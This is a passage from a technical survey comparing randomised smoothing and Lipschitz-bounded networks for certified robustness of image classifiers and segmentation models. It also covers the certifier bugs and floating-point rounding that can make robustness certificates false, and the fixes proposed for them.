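Converting the probabilities with Φ⁻¹ increases the certified radius. The probability p_c is itself Lipschitz, with a constant of about 0.40/σ, the steepest slope of Φ(t/σ). The 2019 paper gives a valid constant twice as large. For p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the raw probabilities give a certified radius of 1.23σ, while the converted scores give 2.33σ.

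In randomised smoothing, the smoothed classifier's Lipschitz constant is known exactly, but its margin has to be estimated from samples. The base classifier may have a very large Lipschitz constant or none at all, because averaging over the noise smooths out abrupt changes in its output. A Lipschitz-bounded network's margin can be computed exactly, and the difficult part is proving that its Lipschitz constant is small.

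### Time and certainty

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer residual network and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image with a ResNet-50, both on a single consumer graphics card. Larger models take longer. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier processes 825 noisy images per second on an A100, so the 100,000 samples for one image take about two minutes. At that rate, certifying the full test set of 10,000 images at one noise level would take two weeks, whereas GloRo certified the same test set in 0.4 seconds.

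For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32. At that rate, certifying one image with 10,000 samples would take more than four hours. If the figure is for a whole batch, it would take about eight minutes.

Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation than certifying. With 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per prediction and reached 65% accuracy. It abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

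The randomised smoothing certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which uses the exact class probabilities, but a deployed system only estimates that classifier's prediction. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can choose a perturbation just inside the certified radius that leaves the top two classes almost tied. The ideal prediction stays the same, but a system with limited samples will often abstain.

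Hu and colleagues object to randomised smoothing for two reasons. First, it requires so many passes through the network that most evaluations have used at most 1,000 test images. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, also conclude that the number of passes rules out real-time use. Second, a certificate may be false, which Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable where security is critical, even at a rate below 0.1%.

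The failure probability of randomised smoothing is a less serious problem than the number of passes it needs. In the truck example, lowering the failure probability α from one in a thousand to one in a million with the same 100,000 votes shrinks the radius only from 1.145 to about 1.135, although Hu and colleagues say that lowering it takes significantly more samples. The failure probability never reaches zero, but an operator can make it negligible with little loss of radius. Deterministic certificates have their own assumption, that rounding errors in the software do not matter.

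### Pretrained models and denoisers

The best argument for randomised smoothing is that its theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so smoothing can certify a large pretrained transformer using only the model's predictions. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs special layers or a special loss, usually has to be trained from scratch, and so far cannot use ordinary attention.

The base classifier has to recognise noisy images, which ordinary training does not include, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that this requirement makes it impractical to use a pretrained classifier directly. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, puts a denoiser in front of the classifier. The denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier, so the same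 certificate applies.

Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model learns to recover images from noisy versions of the form

√α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise,

where the step t sets the amount of noise and α_t is unrelated to the failure probability α. Dividing by √α_t leaves x plus noise with variance (1 − α_t)/α_t, so the method only has to find the step at which this equals the variance that smoothing uses. Diffusion models scale pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles distances. Smoothing noise of σ = 0.25 therefore becomes 0.5, and the matching step has α_t = 0.8. The method multiplies the noisy image by √0.8, runs the denoiser once, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

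One denoising step usually works better than the full sequence that generates images from noise. Each step of the full sequence adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original image, and the model then fills in sharp details that may belong to another class. A single step gives a blurrier image that is more faithful to the original. A deterministic sequence, which adds no noise, did better than a single step but needed 35 evaluations of the diffusion model per noisy image.

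Diffusion training also produces better denoisers than training for a single noise level. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a pretrained classifier was 60.1% accurate when the images were cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level, and 72.3% accurate with one trained on the full range of noise levels. The advantage shrinks when the noise is very strong. On ImageNet at ε = 3, Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1% of images, while the best earlier method they list certified 23.4%.

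Later work has kept the same basic method. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) applies it to CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, and reports better provable robustness without using any training data. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which aims to avoid using a single noise level for all inputs, also builds its base classifiers from diffusion denoisers. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tests methods that denoise in several steps. When these methods denoised each noisy copy five times and took a vote, certified accuracy rose but clean accuracy fell.

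### Scores at the same radii

On ImageNet, the two approaches can be compared at radius ε = 1. Carlini and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 54.3%, which is 32 points higher than LipNeXt's. They used 1,000 randomly chosen test images, so the standard error is about 1.6 points, far too small to explain the lead. Their clean accuracy is also much higher, at 77.1% compared with 41.0%.

Smoothing has one advantage in this comparison, since Carlini and colleagues' classifier, BEiT, was trained on more data than ImageNet contains. But the best earlier smoothing result they list used no extra data and reached 44.6%, about twice LipNeXt's score. Even Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 2019 certified about 37% of 500 images, using 100,000 samples per image.

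The smaller radii reported for the two methods differ, but a certificate at one radius also holds at every smaller one. Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of their ImageNet sample at ε = 0.5, so their method would certify at least that share at ε = 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. The smoothing figures at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1 come from different noise levels, just as the two LipNeXt figures come from separately trained networks.

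The CIFAR-10 table gives accuracy in per cent at each radius. The first smoothing column is for a Wide-ResNet classifier and a diffusion model, both trained only on CIFAR-10. The second is for a vision transformer pretrained on other images. Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned both classifiers on denoised images and tested them on the full test set with 100,000 samples per image. The LipNeXt column is for the 512-million-parameter network trained with generated images.

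| Radius | Smoothing, CIFAR-10 only | Smoothing, pretrained | LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 85.9 | 91.2 | 92.7 |
| 36/255 (0.141) | – | – | 81.7 |
| 0.25 | 76.7 | 79.3 | – |
| 72/255 (0.282) | – | – | 68.6 |
| 108/255 (0.424) | – | – | 55.8 |
| 0.5 | 63.8 | 65.5 | – |

Smoothing is clearly ahead at 108/255. The version trained only on CIFAR-10 certifies 63.8% even at the larger radius of 0.5, eight points more than LipNeXt certifies at 108/255. That version is probably ahead at 72/255 too, since linear interpolation between its values at 0.25 and 0.5 gives about 75%. The order at 36/255 is unclear from these figures, because the pretrained version certifies somewhere between 79.3% and 91.2% and LipNeXt certifies 81.7%.

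At a radius of 1, the small AOL network that Prach and Lampert trained with a target of 4 certifies 30.8% of CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and colleagues' best result with randomised smoothing is 36.4%, and the best earlier smoothing result they list is 39.8%. This deterministic method from 2022 therefore comes within nine points of the best smoothing result at this radius, although the network's clean accuracy is only 59.8%.

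These smoothing scores are from 2022, and small improvements since then are hard to verify on small samples. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, for example, certified 250 ImageNet images, each from a different class. With so few images, a score near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

### Smoothing a Lipschitz-bounded network

Lipschitz-bounded networks can be combined with randomised smoothing. Zhang and colleagues describe the method in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) as a hybrid of the two.

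If the base network's score for each class lies between 0 and 1 and is L-Lipschitz, the smoothed score is also L-Lipschitz. This is because smoothing averages shifted copies of the score function, which can't make it steeper. The general smoothing bound for raw scores also applies, so the smoothed score's Lipschitz constant is at most the smaller of L and 0.40/σ.

A tighter bound uses both facts together. The steepest possible smoothed score comes from a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 at slope L, with the input at its middle. The ramp has a width of 1/L, and noise that lands outside it meets a flat part of the function. The slope of the average is therefore

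L · P(|noise| ≤ 1/(2L)),

where the noise is the component along the ramp. For L = 1 and σ = 0.5, this is the probability that a normal variable lies within one standard deviation of its mean, or about 0.68. The network alone gives a constant of 1 and smoothing alone gives 0.80, so the combination is better than either.

A Lipschitz-bounded network can also reduce the number of samples that randomised smoothing needs. Under Gaussian noise, the variance of an L-Lipschitz network's score is at most L²σ², however many pixels the image has. The variance of a hard vote, which counts 1 for the class and 0 otherwise, can be as high as 1/4. With L = 1 and σ = 0.25, the score's variance is at most 1/16, so when the votes are almost evenly split, the score needs about a quarter as many samples for the same precision.

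The two gains conflict, because a larger σ lowers the combined constant but raises the limit on the variance. At σ = 0.25 the combined constant is 0.95, barely below the network's own. At σ = 0.5 it falls to 0.68, but the limit on the variance is 1/4, no better than for a hard vote. The network must also produce large margins despite a small L.

### Labelling every pixel

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, car or person, to every pixel. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), Massena, Friedrich and colleagues built a Lipschitz-bounded segmentation network with layers from the Orthogonium library. They compared it with SegCertify, a smoothing method that Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2021.

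The Lipschitz certificate first computes a radius for each correctly labelled pixel, equal to the margin divided by √2 · L. Testing each pixel separately would be too pessimistic, because an attacker has only one perturbation for the whole image. A perturbation of length ε moves the vector of all logits by at most Lε, and flipping a pixel of radius r requires moving that pixel's logits by at least L · r. Each pixel has its own logits, so the squares of these movements add up, and the attacker can flip a set of pixels only if the squares of their radii sum to at most ε².

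To find the worst case, the program sorts the pixels by radius and adds up their squares, starting with the smallest. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the four least robust pixels have radii of 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.2. The first two squares add up to 0.0061, which is below ε² = 0.01, but adding the third gives 0.0125. The attacker can flip at most two pixels, although three have radii below 0.1.

Massena and colleagues tested both methods on 1,024×1,024 images from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. They certified the whole test set with the Lipschitz network but only 100 images with SegCertify, at a failure probability of 0.001. The table gives the share of pixels certified as correct, counting pixels on which SegCertify abstains as errors.

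| Radius | Method | Passes | Time per image | Certified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 1 | 0.1 s | 81.8% |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 59.8 s | 53.5% |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 62.1 s | 83.1% |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 0.1 s | 77.3% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 60.3 s | 38.9% |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 63.3 s | 84.8% |

The Lipschitz network is about 600 times faster than SegCertify, which needs at least 80 passes to match its results. With 120 passes, SegCertify leads by 7.5 points at a radius of 0.17. Those certificates also hold at the smaller radius of 0.1, so SegCertify would lead there by at least three points. Running 120 passes instead of 80 takes about one more second per image.

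Using 60 passes probably does so badly because the number of passes limits the radius that can be certified. SegCertify has to keep the chance of any error among a million pixels below 0.001. If that allowance is divided equally among the pixels, 60 passes can certify a radius of at most about 0.55σ, even when they all agree. A radius of 0.17 then requires σ above 0.31. The next value that Massena and colleagues tried was 0.4, and noise at that level makes the scene much harder to recognise. With 120 passes, σ = 0.2 is enough.

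SegCertify seems to spend most of its minute on the statistical test for each pixel, since doubling the number of passes through the network from 60 to 120 adds only about three seconds. Faster software for that test could close much of the speed gap, though smoothing would still need dozens of passes.

Both methods certify very small perturbations in this comparison. At a radius of 0.1, an attacker can change about 650 of the image's three million colour values by one level each. Guarantees for small objects can also be weak even when a high share of pixels is certified. For the class "person", Massena and colleagues measured intersection over union, the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. It was 47.4% without an attack, but the guaranteed minimum at a radius of 0.1 was only 3.8%. On endoscopy images, the certificate at the same radius could not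 rule out that their network would miss 61% of polyp pixels.

SegCertify ran on an unconstrained network, so its lead with 120 passes could come from a tighter certificate or a more accurate network. To find out which, Massena and colleagues ran both certificates on the same Lipschitz-bounded network, using 128×128 photographs of pets and a radius of 0.1. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 samples to overtake the Lipschitz certificate, which made it about 2,000 times slower. This suggests that its lead on Cityscapes comes mainly from being able to use a more accurate network. Massena and colleagues acknowledge that Lipschitz-bounded networks struggle to match the best smoothed segmentation models when there is time for many samples or a diffusion denoiser.

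## Whether the guarantee holds in real software

The proof behind a Lipschitz certificate assumes exact real numbers, but computers round their results. Neural networks usually use the float32 format, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0 instead of 1.

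Rounding errors in the certifier, the program that computes the Lipschitz bound and compares it with the margin, can make a certified radius too large. The network also rounds, so its actual logits differ slightly from those in the theorem. An exact certifier fixes only the first problem. Ordinary programming errors can also make certificates false.

### Faults in GloRo's certifier

Tobler and colleagues found three faults in the certification software that Leino and colleagues published with GloRo. Two are programming errors, which they reported to the developers, and the third comes from rounding.

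The first error is in the power iteration that estimates each layer's spectral norm. After every round, the program divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹, a term added to avoid dividing by zero. If the layer's weights are very small, the vector is much shorter than 10⁻⁹ before the division, which then makes the vector too short and the estimated norm too low. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the program gave a norm of about 9.43 × 10⁻⁶.

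A network can contain such a layer and still work normally, because shrinking one ReLU layer's weights and enlarging the next layer's by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, with no robustness training and a clean accuracy of 98.45%, and rescaled two of its layers this way. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at ε = 1.58, compared with 62.8% for GloRo's own MNIST network. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images, at least 86% of them. Someone could publish a fragile model online, and anyone who checked it with this software would conclude that it was robust.

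The second error occurs when classes tie for the highest logit. GloRo's extra logit should be the highest adjusted score among all classes except the predicted one, but the program leaves out every class whose logit equals the highest. If all the logits are equal, no class remains, the extra logit becomes minus infinity, and the program certifies the prediction at every radius. Such an input lies on a decision boundary, so its true safe distance is zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks by searching for images that make every logit zero.

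The third fault appears when weights are close to the smallest numbers that float32 can represent. For a toy network with two weights of about ±10⁻³⁸, the program computed a Lipschitz bound of exactly zero and certified every output at every radius.

### Why a correct power iteration can still inflate a radius

Repairing the code would not make power iteration safe for certification, because it approaches the spectral norm from below and usually stops slightly short.

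If a network has eight layers and the estimated Lipschitz constant of each is 1% too low, the program reports a valid certified radius of 0.135 as 0.146. It then wrongly counts the image as certified at 36/255, or 0.141. The prediction may still be stable at that distance, but the program has not proved it.

Rounding can have the same effect. According to Murray, Jin and colleagues showed in 2024 that rounding in a certifier can make the computed radii larger than the exact ones, and they found adversarial examples between the two.

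### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny and proved that whenever it certifies an output, the prediction is robust. The proof covers the program's code as well as the formula, and it would have failed if the program had contained any of the three faults. It assumes a few standard mathematical facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The program computes with exact fractions, so its operations do not round. It estimates the spectral norm by Gram iteration, which never gives a value below the true one. The fractions grow longer with every multiplication, so the program cuts the matrix entries to 16 decimal places after each iteration and adds a bound on the resulting error. For square roots it uses Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. Starting from 2, the guesses for √2 are 1.5, 1.41667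 and 1.414216, all above the true value of 1.414214. Stopping early therefore makes the Lipschitz bound larger than necessary, which keeps the guarantee valid.

Computing the spectral norms in exact arithmetic is slow. On a laptop, it took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and just over 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, but each network needs this only once. Certifying an output then takes about 8 milliseconds.

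The certified accuracies were 95.40% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, 79.54% on Fashion-MNIST at 0.25 and 35.95% on CIFAR-10 at 0.141. GloRo's own software gave figures between 0.01 and 0.22 percentage points higher for the same networks. This suggests that its faults have little effect on networks trained in the normal way, and Tobler and colleagues consider it good enough for training. The CIFAR-10 result is low mainly because their program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which do much worse on CIFAR-10 than convolutional ones.

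The Dafny proof also assumes that the network itself computes with real numbers.

### Rounding inside the network

A Lipschitz certificate usually understates the safe distance, possibly by enough to cover the network's rounding errors. Murray tested this on the same three networks, run in float32, using the exact Lipschitz bounds from the Dafny program.

The slack does not always prevent false certificates. Murray searched near the decision boundary for pairs of inputs that the network classifies differently even though the certificate for one covers the other. He collected 30 such pairs for each network and checked every pair in exact arithmetic. The false certificates had radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, at least 70,000 times smaller than 36/255.

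A second search started from ordinary test images at the standard radii. For every certified image, an attack looked for another 8-bit image within the radius that the float32 network classified differently. It found none for the three networks. A false certificate at these radii would require the rounding errors at the two images to exceed both the amount by which the first image passed the test and any slack in the Lipschitz bound. On most images, the errors in normally trained float32 networks are far too small for that. The search could have missed some cases, so its failure to find any is strong evidence but not proof.

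The result changes if an attacker chooses the network's parameters. Murray altered the three networks so that very large values arise inside them and cancel before the output. In exact arithmetic the cancellation barely changes the logits, but in float32 it leaves rounding errors, as in the example with 100 million. The errors in the MNIST network's logits grew about a millionfold, while its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%.

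The changes did not affect the Lipschitz bounds, so the Dafny program still certified 9,549 MNIST test images at ε = 0.3. The attack refuted 24 of those certificates, along with 204 on Fashion-MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). More of the certificates may be false, since the attack does not find every adversarial example. A real-arithmetic certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that a float32 network is robust only if the network comes from a trusted source.

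### Adding a bound on the rounding error

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding error separately, because a larger Lipschitz constant would not account for rounding. Rounding turns a smooth function into one with tiny steps, and two almost identical inputs on either side of a step can give outputs that differ by a fixed amount.

Let M be the computed lead of the predicted class over a rival at the input x, and let L be a Lipschitz bound for the exact lead. Let E₀ bound the rounding error in the lead at x, and let E bound it at every input within ε of x. The argument has three steps:

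1. The exact lead at x is at least M − E₀.
2. Anywhere within ε of x, the exact lead is at least M − E₀ − Lε.
3. The computed lead there is at least M − E₀ − Lε − E.

The prediction is safe if its lead over every rival exceeds Lε plus the two error bounds. If Lε is 0.200 and each error bound is 0.010, the lead has to exceed 0.220 instead of 0.200.

Murray computes the error bounds one layer at a time. A layer can multiply the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm, and it adds rounding errors of its own. If a single operation has a relative error of at most u, a sum of n products has an error of up to about n · u times the sum of the products' absolute values. For float32, u is 2⁻²⁴, so n · u is about 0.00018 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image. The method also checks that no value within the ball can exceed the format's largest number.

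These bounds assume the worst case in every layer, so they often overstate the actual error. Before releasing a model, its developers can tighten the bounds by also running the model in float64, which keeps 53 binary digits. The difference between the two runs shows how large the float32 error is at x, and the float64 run gives the actual sizes of the intermediate values.

Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but wrote the certifier in Python and did not verify its code. The Dafny program's code is verified, but it assumes that the network computes exactly.

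### The cost in certified accuracy

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for six fully connected networks. HIGGS is a physics dataset with 28 measurements per example, and the two EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters in 62 and 47 classes. The last column includes the float64 measurements.

| Dataset | ε | Exact network assumed | float32 | float32, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
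| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

With the measurements, five of the six networks lose at most 1.2 points. The CIFAR-10 network loses 8.4 points with them and 19 without. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers but loses less than one point even without measurements, so size does not explain the difference. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, which is about 207 times ε for CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε for EMNIST. On average, the CIFAR-10 test must reserve slightly more of the lead for rounding than for the perturbation.

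When Murray widened a HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, the share of test points that lost their certificate also rose, from 0.42% to 5.93%. With the measurements, this loss was at most 1.4%.

The certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches, and it certified nothing for the altered networks at the standard radii. Murray runs Gram iteration in float64 and tracks the rounding error, which reduces the 19-hour calculation for CIFAR-10 to 19.5 seconds. Certifying each input then takes 2 to 8 milliseconds on a laptop, or 5 to 16 milliseconds with the measurements included.

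### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN is a public verifier that encloses the network's possible outputs in simpler shapes and can account for rounding. It limits the change to each input value separately, so Murray gave it the largest region of this kind that fits inside the L2 ball, which should make its task easier. The published version's float32 mode verified almost nothing on four of the five image networks, so Murray also tested a modified version that deliberately undercounts rounding errors. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

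| Dataset | Murray, float32, measured | ERAN, exact network assumed | ERAN, float32, lenient | ERAN, float32, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

On CIFAR-10, ERAN does better than the Lipschitz method if the network's arithmetic is assumed to be exact, but accounting for rounding removes more than nine tenths of ERAN's certified accuracy. To account for rounding, ERAN adds an error to every product in its analysis, and these errors build up through the layers. Even without accounting for rounding, ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor.

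All five networks were trained with GloRo, which favours Murray's method in the comparison because it suits his global Lipschitz bound. ERAN might do better on networks trained for its own kind of analysis.

### Large networks and low precision

Murray's certifier covers only fully connected ReLU networks. The theory also allows other activations that act on each entry separately without rounding, such as the absolute value. MaxMin doesn't round, but it acts on pairs of entries, so the theory would need a small extension to include it. Murray expects the theory to extend to convolutions with zero padding. Residual connections, separate batch normalisation layers and smooth activations would each need an extra error term.

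Rounding is a much more serious problem at lower precision. When Murray ran the three image networks in float16, which keeps 11 binary digits, the false certificates had radii between about 0.0004 and 0.009. The largest is roughly a fifteenth of 36/255. The certifier could certify no inputs in float16 on any of the six datasets.

Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, which keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so its rounding errors are eight times larger than those of float16. If the radii of false certificates grew in proportion, they would reach about 0.07 on networks like Murray's, half of 36/255. This figure is an extrapolation and applies to inputs deliberately chosen near the decision boundary. Training in bfloat16 does not by itself make a certificate false, because the certificate's validity depends on the arithmetic the network uses when it makes predictions, and one can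 convert the finished weights to a more precise format first.

Even float32 may be too coarse for a worst-case guarantee on the billion-parameter LipNeXt, which has 32 blocks and 4,096 channels. Each block multiplies by three orthogonal matrices. If these resemble random orthogonal matrices, Murray's formula gives a worst-case error of about 1.2% of the input vector's length for each multiplication. An ImageNet image of average brightness has a length of nearly 200, so one multiplication could add an error of about 2.4, while certifying at 36/255 requires a margin of only 0.2. Actual errors would be far smaller because most rounding errors cancel, but no image could be certified using the worst-case bound. In float64 the same bound is about 500 million times smaller, and accounting for it would remove almost no certificates, so one could run such a network in float64 when a strict guarantee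 is needed.

Many graphics processors multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in float32, which reduces the error considerably. Murray leaves the analysis of this mixed arithmetic to future work.

### Layers that are not quite 1-Lipschitz

A certificate with L = 1 also requires the stored weights to keep the network's Lipschitz constant at or below 1. Rounding the entries of an orthogonal matrix can push its spectral norm slightly above 1. If every norm in the 32-block LipNeXt were 1.001, the product over its 96 matrix multiplications would be 1.10, and radii computed with L = 1 would be 10% too large. A certifier can avoid this by computing an upper bound on the norm of each stored matrix and dividing the margin by the product of these bounds.

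Programming errors can cause much larger violations. When Boissin and colleagues tested published layers for the Orthogonium library, they found that the original code for the Householder activation lacked a factor of 1/√2, so the activation's Lipschitz constant was √2 instead of 1. With one such activation, a certificate that assumes L = 1 overstates the radius by 41%, and with ten the overstatement could reach a factor of 32. The corrected version has singular values within 0.00001 of 1.

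They also noticed that the proofs for SOC assume circular padding while its code uses zero padding, and considered the effect on the Lipschitz constant hard to determine. The mismatch looks harmless for the original SOC. The matrix of a skew-symmetric kernel is still skew-symmetric with zero padding, so its full exponential is still orthogonal.

Orthogonium's tests let singular values deviate from 1 by 0.0001 to 0.005, depending on the method. This tolerance is strict enough to catch a missing factor, but passing the tests does not replace a certified bound.
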